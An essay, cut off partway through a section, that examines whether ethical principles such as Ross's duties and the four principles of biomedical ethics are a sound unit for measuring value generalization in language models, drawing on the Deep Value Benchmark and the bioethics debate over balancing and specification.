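# Whether abstract ethical principles are a sound unit for measuring learned values

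## What a value generalization test measures and where principle labels enter

Large language models learn much of their behavior from examples of choices. Developers collect pairs of responses, record which one people or other models rated higher, and train the model to produce responses like it. An assistant can also learn from a user's own history, for example by using twenty past choices to predict the next one. In both cases, the examples cover only some of the situations the model will face, so much depends on value generalization, which is how a value learned from some choices carries over to choices of a different kind.

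To test value generalization, researchers need a way to state which value a choice expresses, and many use abstract ethical principles. Some take these from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed a handful of basic duties in 1930. Others use the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. A researcher labels one option in a choice "justice" and the other "non-maleficence", then records which one the model picks. Bioethicists have argued since the 1970s about whether principles this general can decide particular cases, or whether moral judgment depends on narrower rules, on precedents, or on the reasons present in each situation. That argument also matters for interpreting what a research team has measured when it reports that a model "learned non-maleficence".

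The unit of a test is the kind of thing its designers treat as a value when they label and score choices. It could be a principle such as justice, a rule such as "do not deceive", a settled case, or a reason, meaning a fact about a situation that counts for or against an option. A principle label marks an option as serving or violating a named principle. The target is the answer the designers count as the correct generalization.

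### How the Deep Value Benchmark works

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn the values behind a person's choices or only the surface features that come with them. In one example, the user of a healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when the wait is longer, and all of these doctors happen to practice family medicine. The assistant would recommend any doctor who explains things well if it had learned the value, but would recommend family doctors if it had learned only the coincidence.

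The benchmark creates this coincidence on purpose. Each trial involves two values, v₁ and v₂, and two surface features, s₁ and s₂. The model first reads a list of past choices in which an invented user always took the option combining v₁ with s₁ over the option combining v₂ with s₂. Suppose v₁ is non-maleficence, v₂ is justice, s₁ is formal language and s₂ is informal language. The user has then always chosen the harm-avoiding, formal option, so either the value or the formality would explain every choice. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a new option that combines non-maleficence with informal language or one that combines justice with formal language. The whole trial takes place in a single prompt, without retraining.

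Ashkinaze and colleagues score the answers with what they call the Deep Value Generalization Rate, or DVGR:

DVGR = (1/K) · Σ 1[predictionᵢ = (v₁, s₂)]

K is the number of test questions. The bracketed term equals 1 when the model picks the target option (v₁, s₂), which keeps the old value and changes the surface feature, and 0 when it picks the other option. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and one that picks at random scores 0.5 on average.

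Earlier work used this design outside ethics. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed OpenAI's GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one version, every positive review was about a film and every negative review was about a restaurant. They then tested the model on items where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over topic. Si and colleagues called this a feature bias and pointed out that a user might have intended either feature.

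Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the test by deciding in advance which of the features a model ought to follow, and by using a moral principle as one of them. Someone has to judge whether an option serves non-maleficence, whereas whether a review came from a film site is a matter of record.

### Where the labels come from

Ashkinaze and colleagues used six of Ross's duties as their values: beneficence, fidelity, justice, non-maleficence, reparation and self-improvement. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Because these duties can conflict, they suit a test that uses conflicts between values. Earlier writers on machine ethics had recommended them, and Ashkinaze and colleagues add that AI developers' common aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant resembles beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence. The researchers dropped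 a seventh duty, gratitude, after pilot runs because it was unclear what a grateful software agent should do differently.

Five more values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. Researchers have validated the theory across cultures and often used it in work on AI. These five are the theory's social values. Ashkinaze and colleagues left out personal values, such as hedonism and achievement, because they wanted standards for how an agent should treat people. Each trial sets two duties or two Schwartz values against each other.

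The benchmark gives each value a one-line definition for AI agents, and some of these definitions differ from their source. Ross grounded fidelity in promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation. The benchmark defines fidelity as being honest and truthful, without mentioning promises. Ross based reparation on a previous wrongful act, but the benchmark defines it as correcting past errors. A contract-review tool that fixes its own misreading of a clause has corrected an error, but it need not have wronged anyone. A result about "reparation" therefore applies to the benchmark's one-line definition.

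Ashkinaze and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the surface features as pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. Removing duplicates left 38 pairs, and they kept 20 based on crowdworkers' ratings. The settings are eight fields in which startups were selling AI assistants, including healthcare, law and finance. Typical work activities for these settings come from a US government database of occupations.

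Ashkinaze and colleagues next had the option texts written to fit value labels they had already fixed, and this order matters most for the question of units. In the prompt, they supplied the two values with their definitions, the two surface features and the setting, and asked for one option for each combination of value and feature. Each option had to display its value and feature clearly without naming the value. The principles were therefore set in advance rather than inferred from existing choices.

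The test has 12,000 questions, drawn from 400 combinations of values, features and settings. Each question follows a short, medium or long list of past choices. The medium list has 20 choices and the long list has 40. The paper's method description gives the short list five choices, but its results give it four.

### What nine models did

Across 104,725 usable answers, the nine models had an average rate of 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. In about seven questions out of ten, the models predicted that the user would keep the surface feature and give up the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt on a smaller sample of 1,302 questions. In one they asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and in the other they told it to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

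| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow underlying values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
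| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

With results pooled across models, the instruction raised the rate to 0.33 and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25. The written rationales often mentioned the surface features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that writing out the reasoning made those features more salient. The number of past choices made almost no difference, with rates of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30 from the shortest list to the longest. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, but the evidence is weak because the smaller model did better in just three of five comparisons within a model family.

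Ashkinaze and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025, and the newest models they tested date from April of that year. Nobody appears to have published results for later models, so the numbers describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

The rate varies more by value than by model. It was 0.51 when the user's preferred value was tradition and 0.42 when it was universalism, and it was lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each value's distinctiveness and popularity on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of distinctiveness was associated with about 25% higher odds that a model followed the value, and each extra point of popularity with about 14% lower odds. The analysis is correlational, and they call it exploratory, but it suggests that the rate for a value may partly reflect how easy its definition is to recognize in paraphrase. In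 the benchmark, respecting tradition means respecting traditional culture and religion, so a text about an AI scheduling tool stands out if it mentions religious custom, whereas a text about a tool that keeps improving itself sounds like any product description.

### What the human checks covered

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three studies with crowdworkers to make sure that their materials meant what they were supposed to mean.

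In the earliest study, 28 people read an explanation, with examples, of the difference between deep values and shallow preferences, then rated pairs of values and pairs of surface features on a five-point scale. With midpoint ratings excluded, they put 70% of the pairs on the expected side. This rose to about 90% for the 20 feature pairs used in the benchmark, but Ashkinaze and colleagues had chosen those 20 using the same ratings, so some of the increase comes from the selection.

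A second study tested whether the option texts expressed their intended values. Twenty people saw a user's task, two options, and a statement that the user preferred one value to another, with both values named and defined. They were asked which option the user would prefer and gave the expected answer in 182 of 200 trials (91%). They had first worked through a practice item that explained why the expected answer made sense. The result shows that people who are given a value's definition can identify the text written from it, but not that people who read the options without the names and definitions would think of non-maleficence.

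In the last study, 21 people learned that one option combined a particular value with a particular surface feature, and that the other had the opposite pairing. They matched the pairings to the options correctly in 205 of 210 trials (98%). This check is weaker than the 98% suggests, because a participant who knew which option was formal and which was informal could get every item right while ignoring the values.

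No human did the models' task of predicting the next choice from a list of past choices without being told the values behind them. So there is no human rate to compare with 0.30, and people might also have relied on the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues did give models the two checks that the crowdworkers had taken, on which the models scored 95% and 99%, and concluded that models have trouble inferring the value behind a pattern of choices when they aren't told it. That is plausible, but the checks were also easier because no earlier choices favored the wrong option.

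Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They built a worst case in which values and surface features correlate perfectly, which seldom happens in real life. They grant that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, because values are less visible than surface features and do not always guide people's choices. They suggest that differences between models or over time may be more informative than the raw rates. They tested models only through examples in a prompt and did no training. Their findings are limited to the models, values and features they chose.

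### Policies in place of cases

Another limit is that the option texts can closely paraphrase the definitions of the principles they represent. In one sample question, a user chooses between two AI tools for analyzing contracts. The option for non-maleficence, defined as the principle that an agent should not harm others, is a tool "prioritizing methods that minimize potential negative impacts on individuals involved". The option for reparation, defined as the principle that an agent should correct past errors, is a tool that works by "ensuring any prior analytical errors are identified and corrected efficiently".

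These items describe an agent's general policy, and nobody in the scenario is about to be harmed. A reader cannot tell who the individuals are, what might happen to them, or what the first tool would do with a given contract that the second would not. A high rate on such items would show that a model can recognize a policy of harm avoidance and expect the user to want it again when it is worded differently. That ability is useful, but neither a high rate nor a low one would show whether the model would notice a harm in a situation described without the vocabulary of harm.

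The general wording also blurs the line between value and surface feature. In another sample trial about legal work, the user always picks the agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over the agent that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. One of the harm-avoiding options adds that regular updates may help prevent problems, so the surface feature serves the value, at least in that text. The test question then offers a harm-avoiding agent that seldom reports and an error-correcting agent that reports often. A model that picks the second may have reasonably concluded that this user wants to be kept informed about legal matters, but the scoring counts that choice as a failure.

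### How other tests attach labels

Other work besides the Deep Value Benchmark also uses principles, but the ways of attaching them vary. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes existing everyday dilemmas and has a model name the single most dominant value behind each option in one to four words. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses a finer scheme for clinical choices, tagging each option as promoting, violating or leaving untouched each of the four principles of medical ethics. The two options in a choice cannot have the same non-neutral tag for a principle, so the data cannot show that both promote a patient's welfare but one does so more than the other.

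Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, also chose their values before writing the text. They built each of 208 vignettes about rare diseases from a disease, its symptoms and a pair of principles meant to conflict, then scored the finished options separately to check whether they expressed the intended principles. All eleven models they tested favored the justice options. Zhao and colleagues then split justice, as few such studies do, into four ways of allocating resources: by greatest need, by correcting disadvantage, by equal shares, and by greatest total benefit. Under this scheme, two options can both count as just and still recommend different acts. The models' preference for justice was mostly a preference for equal shares, and they responded little to how ill the patient was. The finding that the models prioritize justice was therefore accurate as a description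 of the labels, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the models put the sickest patients first.

A worse problem is that this scheme and the Deep Value Benchmark can classify the same act under different principles. Zhao and colleagues count giving a scarce drug to the patients who will gain the most from it as a form of justice. In the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues define beneficence as maximizing aggregate good, and justice as concern for how benefits are distributed, not only for their total. Under these definitions, the same act would count as beneficence, quite possibly at the expense of justice. A model that behaved consistently could therefore be scored as favoring justice on one test and as giving it no weight on the other.

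The choice of scorer can also change the result. *STONIC* (2026) measured how closely different ways of profiling a model's values agree, using 35 model configurations. It found that value labels changed with the scorer and that the order of the options affected the models' choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues addressed the order effect by randomizing the options. Because they assigned their labels in advance, they did not check them with a second scorer.

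Researchers also use principle labels when they study value generalization through training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four models on one value at a time and measured how each copy's adherence to other values changed. They used 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. To measure adherence, they gave the models scenarios where two named values support different actions, and had a language model score how well each action fitted the value in question.

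Liu and colleagues then asked what would have predicted the shifts. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Similarity between the models' internal activations when responding in line with each value, or against it, was a much better predictor, at 0.45. Values with similar descriptions do not necessarily shift together in training, which is evidence against predicting a model's generalization from the definitions of principles. The study's scoring, however, still depends on values that someone named.

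### A case with the facts in view

The following case, by contrast, involves a single concrete choice. An adult patient is losing blood and will almost certainly die without a transfusion of donor blood. The patient is competent, understands the danger, and refuses. The medical team can respect the refusal and do what it can by other means, or override it and transfuse.

Labeling these options looks easy. The systematic review *Ethics in the operating room* covers several papers on Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood, and all of them describe the problem as beneficence against respect for autonomy. Respecting the refusal gets the autonomy label and overriding it gets the beneficence label. (The patient's motive can stay open here, but the donor matters. Glover, Adkins and colleagues (2026), in *Reconsidering blood refusal*, discuss the Witnesses' updated acceptance of autologous transfusion,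 in which patients receive their own blood.)

The European Court of Human Rights decided a real case of this kind in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). Doctors had transfused a Jehovah's Witness during emergency surgery although she had refused blood of any kind. The court treated competent adults as free to decide about medical treatment, including transfusion, but required a refusal of life-saving treatment to be clear, specific and unambiguous, and to reflect the patient's current wishes. It found a violation of her right to respect for private life because the process that led to the transfusion had left out essential information about how she had documented her wishes.

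The decision depended on the patient's competence, how clear the refusal was and who knew about it, but the two labels include none of these facts. A labeler could apply the same two labels to the choice about the conscious patient above and to a choice about an unconscious patient who signed a vague card ten years ago. Many people who would respect the first refusal would hesitate over the second. Because the labels are the same in both cases, a designer has to use the facts to set a target for the second patient.

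## The case for principles: duties, balancing and specification

Defenders of principles can accept that the labels "autonomy" and "beneficence" fit both the conscious patient and the one with the ten-year-old card, because they never expected a principle's name to settle a case. They claim that a short list of principles covers most of what matters morally, and that people can reason from the list to a verdict in a disciplined way. Bioethicists call this method principlism when the principles have no fixed ranking, and much of its structure goes back to Ross.

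### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued mainly against the view that people have only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Suppose keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to the person it was made to, breaking it would bring 1,001 units to someone else, and all other consequences are equal. On this view, the person who made the promise must break it. Ross thought this gave promises too little weight and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking one. He also rejected Kant's view that some duties allow no exceptions, since most people would miss a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident.

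Ross listed several duties, each resting on a different kind of fact. Fidelity rests on a promise, reparation on a past wrong, and gratitude on a service received. Beneficence and self-improvement rest on people's ability to improve others' condition or their own. Ross understood justice narrowly, as the duty to distribute happiness according to merit. He did not claim that the list was complete.

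Ross apologized for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests an appearance that might turn out to be false, when he meant something real but partial. If someone breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress, the act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Ross called each tendency a parti-resultant attribute because it comes from one aspect of the act, and he called actual rightness a toti-resultant attribute because it depends on the act's whole nature. He compared the tendencies to gravity. A body tends to move toward each mass that attracts it, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it.

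On this account, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but Ross gave no way to calculate that balance. He thought that non-maleficence generally binds more strictly than beneficence, and that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a good deal of weight. Beyond that he saw no general rules for comparing duties, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. He considered the general principles as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, but a verdict about a particular act only a probable opinion.

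A duty that is outweighed by another still counts for something. Ross observed that people who rightly break a promise feel compunction and recognize that they should make it up to the other person somehow. A test that records only which of two options a model picks can't show whether the model gives the outweighed duty any weight. Two models that both override a patient's refusal would get the same score, even if one gave the refusal no weight and the other gave it serious weight.

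The duties also overlap more than their labels suggest. Ross brought beneficence, self-improvement and justice under one general principle, that people should produce as much good as possible. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties in his theory and leaves out justice and self-improvement. The Deep Value Benchmark treats all three as separate values. In a trial that set beneficence against self-improvement, a model would be choosing, in Ross's terms, between two applications of the same principle.

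### From the Belmont Report to the four principles

American research ethics adopted a similar list for practical reasons. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on human subjects. Existing codes, including the one that judges at Nuremberg had applied to doctors who experimented on prisoners, consisted of rules. In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the commission found that such rules often failed to cover complex situations, conflicted with one another, or were hard to interpret, and it proposed three broader principles for writing, criticizing and interpreting rules. When a rule doesn't fit a case, people need something more general to guide how they revise it, and this is still among the best arguments for principles.

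The first principle, respect for persons, requires researchers to treat people as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. Beneficence includes both avoiding harm and maximizing benefits. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. The commission's members reportedly agreed on cases more easily than on moral theory, and the commission acknowledged that these principles could not resolve every problem beyond dispute. In one of its examples, respect for persons alone is a reason to let prisoners volunteer for research and also a reason to protect them from the pressure to volunteer that comes with being in prison. A labeler could therefore correctly tag either policy "respect for persons".

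Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published their textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in the same year. The ninth edition appeared in February 2026, though most published criticism addresses the eighth (2019) or earlier editions. Their four principles separate non-maleficence from beneficence, as Ross did but the commission did not. A surgeon who must risk harming a patient to help them therefore faces a conflict between two principles in Beauchamp and Childress's scheme, but a conflict within one principle in the commission's.

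Beauchamp and Childress started from different moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp describes himself as a rule utilitarian, who judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences, while Childress is a Christian deontologist, who thinks some duties hold whatever the consequences. Their agreement on four principles despite this difference is part of the argument for using them. A hospital ethics committee has to decide cases while philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism and Kant, and patients have no reason to defer to a doctor's preferred moral theory. Mid-level principles allow people who would justify them differently to discuss the same case.

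Since their third edition, Beauchamp and Childress have based the principles on the common morality, their term for the norms that all people committed to morality share. They think these norms gained their authority over time by helping people in many societies to flourish. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), they call this position common-morality principlism. They combine it with reflective equilibrium, a method from the political philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust both their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. A firm judgment about a patient can therefore lead them to revise their understanding of a principle.

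Some critics doubt that the foundation is as universal as this suggests. In a special issue for the book's fortieth anniversary, the bioethicist Griffin Trotter accepted that a common morality exists but argued that it is thin. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, summarizes Trotter's view that many of the book's norms come from modern liberal beliefs popular among Western intellectuals. This seems more damaging to the detailed norms than to the principles, since almost everyone agrees that injuring people needs justification. But people agree on the principles so easily only because they are so general, and principles that general don't determine whether to transfuse a patient. Beauchamp and Childress therefore need a reliable way to get from a principle to a verdict, and they use two methods, specification and balancing.

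### Balancing

Balancing means judging which of the conflicting principles weighs more in a particular situation. Beauchamp and Childress give the example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but stays at the hospital because a patient will die without her. They think the emergency is a good and sufficient reason for breaking the promise. To prevent people from overriding a principle whenever they feel like it, they also set conditions. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, quotes five of them from the fourth edition (1994), which come to the following:

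1. There are better reasons for acting on the overriding principle than on the one it overrides.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic chance of success.
3. No morally better alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the main aim.
5. The person acting tries to limit its bad effects.

Suppose the medical team is considering a forced transfusion for the conscious patient who refuses blood. The transfusion would probably save his life, which satisfies the second condition. The team can satisfy the third if it has already tried drugs, other fluids and surgery to stop the bleeding, and the fourth and fifth by giving no more blood than necessary and caring for him well afterwards. So the decision depends on whether the reasons for transfusing are better than the reasons for respecting his refusal.

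He will almost certainly die if the team respects his refusal, which is a strong reason to treat him. But he understands the danger, the body is his, and the loss will fall mostly on him. To treat him, the team would also have to restrain or sedate a conscious man who is telling them to stop. Beauchamp and Childress sided with the patient in a comparable case. Larry McAfee, who was quadriplegic, wanted to disconnect the ventilator that kept him alive, and they endorsed a Georgia court's finding that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life.

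The weights change with the facts. An unconscious patient's refusal has less weight when it rests on a vague card signed ten years ago, because the card may no longer reflect what the patient wants, and nobody can undo the mistake if the team wrongly relies on it. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, consider a case in which parents refuse treatment for a young child on religious grounds. The treatment carries little risk or burden, and the child will surely die without it. DeMarco and Ford conclude that the benefit is great enough to override the parents' authority, but that a smaller benefit or a heavier burden might change the answer.

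### Specification

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification as an alternative to balancing. He suggested that when two norms conflict, people should make them more precise instead of weighing them. They add details about who, what, when and how until the norms give guidance in the case and no longer conflict. People can use the more precise norms again in similar cases, whereas balancing leaves the norms unchanged and only decides which one prevails this time.

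A narrower norm has to remain a version of the original. Richardson's main requirement, as DeMarco and Ford explain it, is that any act satisfying the new norm must also satisfy the old one. If S(N) is the set of acts that satisfy the original norm N, and N′ is the specified norm, then:

S(N′) ⊆ S(N)

Beauchamp and Childress offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. Richardson objected that a patient might change their mind and lose competence before rewriting the directive. A doctor who followed it would then satisfy the rule without respecting the patient's autonomy. DeMarco and Ford suggest that the rule should tell doctors to respect autonomy by following the directive, so that the original principle stays in the text and limits how doctors apply the rule. Richardson also required the new clauses to qualify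 the norm in substance, so he did not count a mere list of exceptions as a specification.

Richardson adds a test of coherence, by which a specification is better the more it supports, and gains support from, the other norms and judgments that people accept on reflection. This test is needed because narrowing alone cannot identify a good specification. "Respect the refusals of competent adults who were born on a Tuesday" passes the subset test but fails the coherence test, because no other norm gives a reason for the Tuesday clause and because the clause would deny protection to an otherwise identical patient born on a Wednesday. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) discusses the method as a way to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its use in particular cases, in answer to the charge that applied ethics lacks theoretical support.

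For the conscious patient who refuses blood, respect for autonomy might become a duty to respect a refusal of life-saving treatment when it is clear, specific and current, and comes from a competent adult who understands the danger. Several of these conditions match what the European Court of Human Rights required in the case of the Spanish hospital. Beneficence might become a duty to give life-saving treatment to patients who need it and have not refused it in this way. The two norms no longer conflict, and the team should respect the refusal. For the unconscious patient, the first norm does not apply because the card is vague and old, so under the second, the team should transfuse. Somebody still has to decide how old a card can be before it no longer counts as current.

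Beauchamp also specifies a rule against disrespecting a parent's refusal of treatment for a child, adding an exception for refusals that amount to abuse or neglect or that violate the child's rights. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood that a child needs, the refusal counts as neglect, so the rule no longer protects it. DeMarco and Ford reach a similar verdict by balancing, but they consider the seriousness of the harm and the burden of treatment. They also point out that Beauchamp's rule may break Richardson's ban on merely adding exceptions.

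Tapper and Millett (2014), in *Is Professional Ethics Grounded in General Ethical Principles?*, question whether the principle supports the narrower norm at all. Surgeons and patients both have autonomy, so a general principle of respect for autonomy applies to both and cannot by itself explain why the patient should have the last word on treatment when they disagree. A defender of specification can answer that coherence allows other premises to support the norm, such as the fact that the treatment happens to the patient's body. That answer is fair, but it means that autonomy supplies only part of the argument for a norm named after it.

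In 1992, David DeGrazia described what he called specified principlism as the most promising model, though one that needed development. It keeps general principles but uses specification to connect them to cases through increasingly specific norms, which it justifies by how well they fit together. DeGrazia also suggested merging specification with balancing. This has some appeal, since a doctor who explains why autonomy outweighs beneficence for a particular patient has nearly stated a narrower norm. Beauchamp and Childress adopted Richardson's method of specification but rejected the merger. They warned that a specification may be arbitrary or partial, and thought some conflicts would still require balancing.

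### Whether principles need an account of the good

Shea, in *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), objects that both methods rely on an account of what is good for people, which principlism does not provide. To specify beneficence and non-maleficence, people have to say what counts as a benefit or a harm. To balance two principles, they have to compare what is at stake under each. Shea argues that a principle's weight in a given case depends on the importance of the goods and evils involved. He also finds that several of Beauchamp and Childress's own arguments about conflicts depend on disputable assumptions about well-being.

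The transfusion case supports his objection. Transfusing is usually labeled as beneficence, which assumes that survival would benefit this patient most. Suppose the patient believes that living with donor blood in his body would be worse than dying. If a good life is one lived by a person's own considered values, then respecting his refusal may be the beneficent act as well as the one that respects autonomy, and the two principles do not conflict. If his good consists in health and continued life whatever he believes, the conflict is real. A labeler who tags the transfusion "beneficence" takes a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to.

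Beauchamp and Childress describe their work as a framework or practical guide, not a philosophical theory. They also have a good reason not to adopt a theory of well-being, because they would lose the agreement among people of different outlooks that made the four principles attractive. A principlist can add that most cases don't require one. Nearly every account of well-being treats pain, disability and early death as bad in ordinary circumstances, so clinicians can usually recognize a harm without choosing between accounts. This answer works for routine medicine but less well when patients and doctors disagree about what is good for the patient, and test designers who look for ethical dilemmas will collect many such cases.

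### Whether balancing is more than intuition

Tomlinson argues that Beauchamp and Childress give reasons for their verdicts but not for the weights behind them. The emergency at the hospital is a reason to break the promise to the son, but the example assumes without argument that saving the patient's life outweighs keeping the promise. Nobody objects to that assumption because everyone shares it. However, Beauchamp and Childress also assume the weights in harder cases. Their justification for a doctor telling a patient about a positive HIV test result he does not want to hear is a single sentence that refers to the possible consequences.

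He finds the McAfee case more puzzling. Elsewhere in the book, Beauchamp and Childress write that paternalism becomes easier to justify as the risk of irreversible harm increases. Death is irreversible, so Tomlinson asks why McAfee's refusal outweighed it, and he finds no answer in the text. He thinks the five conditions don't help either. The first only repeats that the reasons should be better, and the others identify conflicts that people could avoid or reduce. Once the team has exhausted the alternatives to blood, it still has to weigh the competing considerations, and the conditions don't help it do that.

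Tomlinson seems to be right about what the conditions do, but avoiding a conflict is valuable. He mentions that McAfee dropped his demand to disconnect the ventilator after disability groups offered him alternatives to the institutions where he had been living. A serious search for a morally better alternative could have changed the case before anyone compared autonomy with the preservation of life.

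Ross answered the more general complaint that a list of duties gives people no principle for deciding between them. He argued that those who want to maximize good have the same problem, because they must compare goods as different as knowledge and pleasure without a principle for doing so. This is a fair reply to utilitarians, but it does not show that anyone's weighing is reasoned.

DeMarco and Ford have a better reply. They distinguish intuitive balancing, in which people only report that one value matters more, from deliberative balancing, in which they give reasons for the weights. In their example of the sick child, they appeal to the parents' responsibility to protect the child and to the risks that people accept in everyday life. They also state which changes in the facts could reverse the verdict, so a critic can dispute any of these steps. Risks, harms and the seriousness of a parent's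 convictions vary by degree, and DeMarco and Ford think balancing handles this variation better than a finished rule does.

Richardson thought that balancing tends to hide the real reasons for a decision and gives people an excuse for laziness. DeMarco and Ford respond that his own method, specification, hides more. In one of his examples, the parents of a severely malformed newborn ask doctors to stop feeding the child. Richardson narrows the norm against killing so that it depends partly on whether the infant could ever become self-conscious and whether the infant would be "better off dead". Applying that last phrase requires weighing the infant's prospects, but someone who sees only the finished norm cannot tell how Richardson weighed them or why self-consciousness matters so much. DeMarco and Ford note that Richardson also uses balancing to decide whether a person may use disposable diapers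 despite the damage to the environment.

DeMarco and Ford's argument shows that balancing can be much more than a reported feeling, and that specification depends on it more than Richardson allowed. But it does not fully answer Tomlinson, because two people can agree on every fact about the patient who refuses blood, hear each other's reasons, and still give different weights to his life and his refusal. DeMarco and Ford accept this and consider the respectful disagreement that results an advantage of balancing. This disagreement is a difficulty for test designers, because a test with one target per question has to treat one of those people as wrong.

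### What principles offer a tester

Principles nevertheless have practical advantages for building a test, starting with how few labels they require. Four principles make only six pairs and the six duties in the Deep Value Benchmark make fifteen, compared with 2,145 for the 66 values that Liu and colleagues took from Anthropic's constitution. With so few pairs, researchers can test each one many times in different settings.

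Bioethicists also apply the same four principles to very different subjects, such as consent, research approval, the allocation of resources and genetic engineering. A test of value generalization needs this breadth because its designers must be able to say that two dissimilar choices involve the same value. The principle of autonomy can connect a choice in a hospital to a choice about reviewing contracts, although the connection may turn out to be loose. A norm about competent adults who refuse blood transfusions is too specific to do so.

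Many raters and readers will already know the vocabulary of principles. Shea, a critic of principlism, calls it probably the most popular approach in biomedical ethics and says that clinicians, students, policymakers and laypeople can all use it. The bioethicist Robert Veatch has compared theories with one to ten principles and argues that their lists have more in common than people suppose. If he is right, researchers could translate some results from one list to another. They would have to check the definitions first, since what counts as justice in one test can count as beneficence in another.

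Because the principles have no fixed ranking, designers can also choose any two and write a situation in which each favors a different option. Zhao and colleagues did this with rare diseases, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did it with AI assistants. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert denied that such principles can direct action, but even they treated the principles as headings for things worth considering, which would be enough to organize a set of test questions.

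The philosopher John McMillan has described a problem with such easy labeling. Newcomers to bioethics put an issue under one of the four principles and then rule that autonomy beats the other three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this gets in the way of careful reasoning about the actual problem. Beauchamp and Childress never intended people to use the principles this way, and they reject any standing priority for autonomy. But a test that labels one option "autonomy" and scores a model on whether it keeps choosing autonomy rewards the same habit.

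Ross's distinction between the two kinds of attribute explains why a single principle label is the wrong target. The label records a parti-resultant attribute, such as that an option serves autonomy in some respect, whereas a target is a claim about what someone should choose, or would choose, given the whole situation. A person who has preferred avoiding harm to promoting justice twenty times has good reason to choose differently the next time if the harm is trivial and the injustice severe, and principlists would regard that as ordinary moral judgment. Some philosophers deny that any set of norms could capture such judgment, a thesis that *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines, but a principlist can reject the single-label target without accepting that thesis.

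In principlism, reasoning starts from a bare principle, but a specified norm or a balanced judgment decides the case. A designer who followed this approach would keep "autonomy" as the heading for both transfusion cases. The answer key would also include either the norm about competent, clear and current refusals, or the reasons for each verdict together with the facts that would reverse it. The designer could then set different targets for the conscious patient and the patient with the old card, and explain why they differ.

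## The case for rules: Clouser and Gert's critique of principles

Specification and balancing do not settle how much the principle itself contributes to a verdict. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert thought it contributed almost nothing. In their 1990 article, *A Critique of Principlism*, they coined "principlism" to criticize people who use "principles" in place of both moral theory and particular moral rules. They had an alternative in the theory of moral rules that Gert had published in 1970.

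### Headings without a theory

Clouser and Gert did not object to general principles that sum up a whole theory, such as John Stuart Mill's principle of utility, because someone unsure how to apply one can go back to the theory for help. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, traces their argument through to a 2006 textbook that they wrote with the psychiatrist Charles Culver. On their account, Beauchamp and Childress took the main concern of a different thinker for each of their four principles: autonomy from Kant, justice from Rawls, beneficence from Mill and non-maleficence from Gert himself. Clouser and Gert argue that because the theories behind these concerns were left out, nothing connects the four principles, and a doctor who finds autonomy in conflict with beneficence has no common theory to consult.

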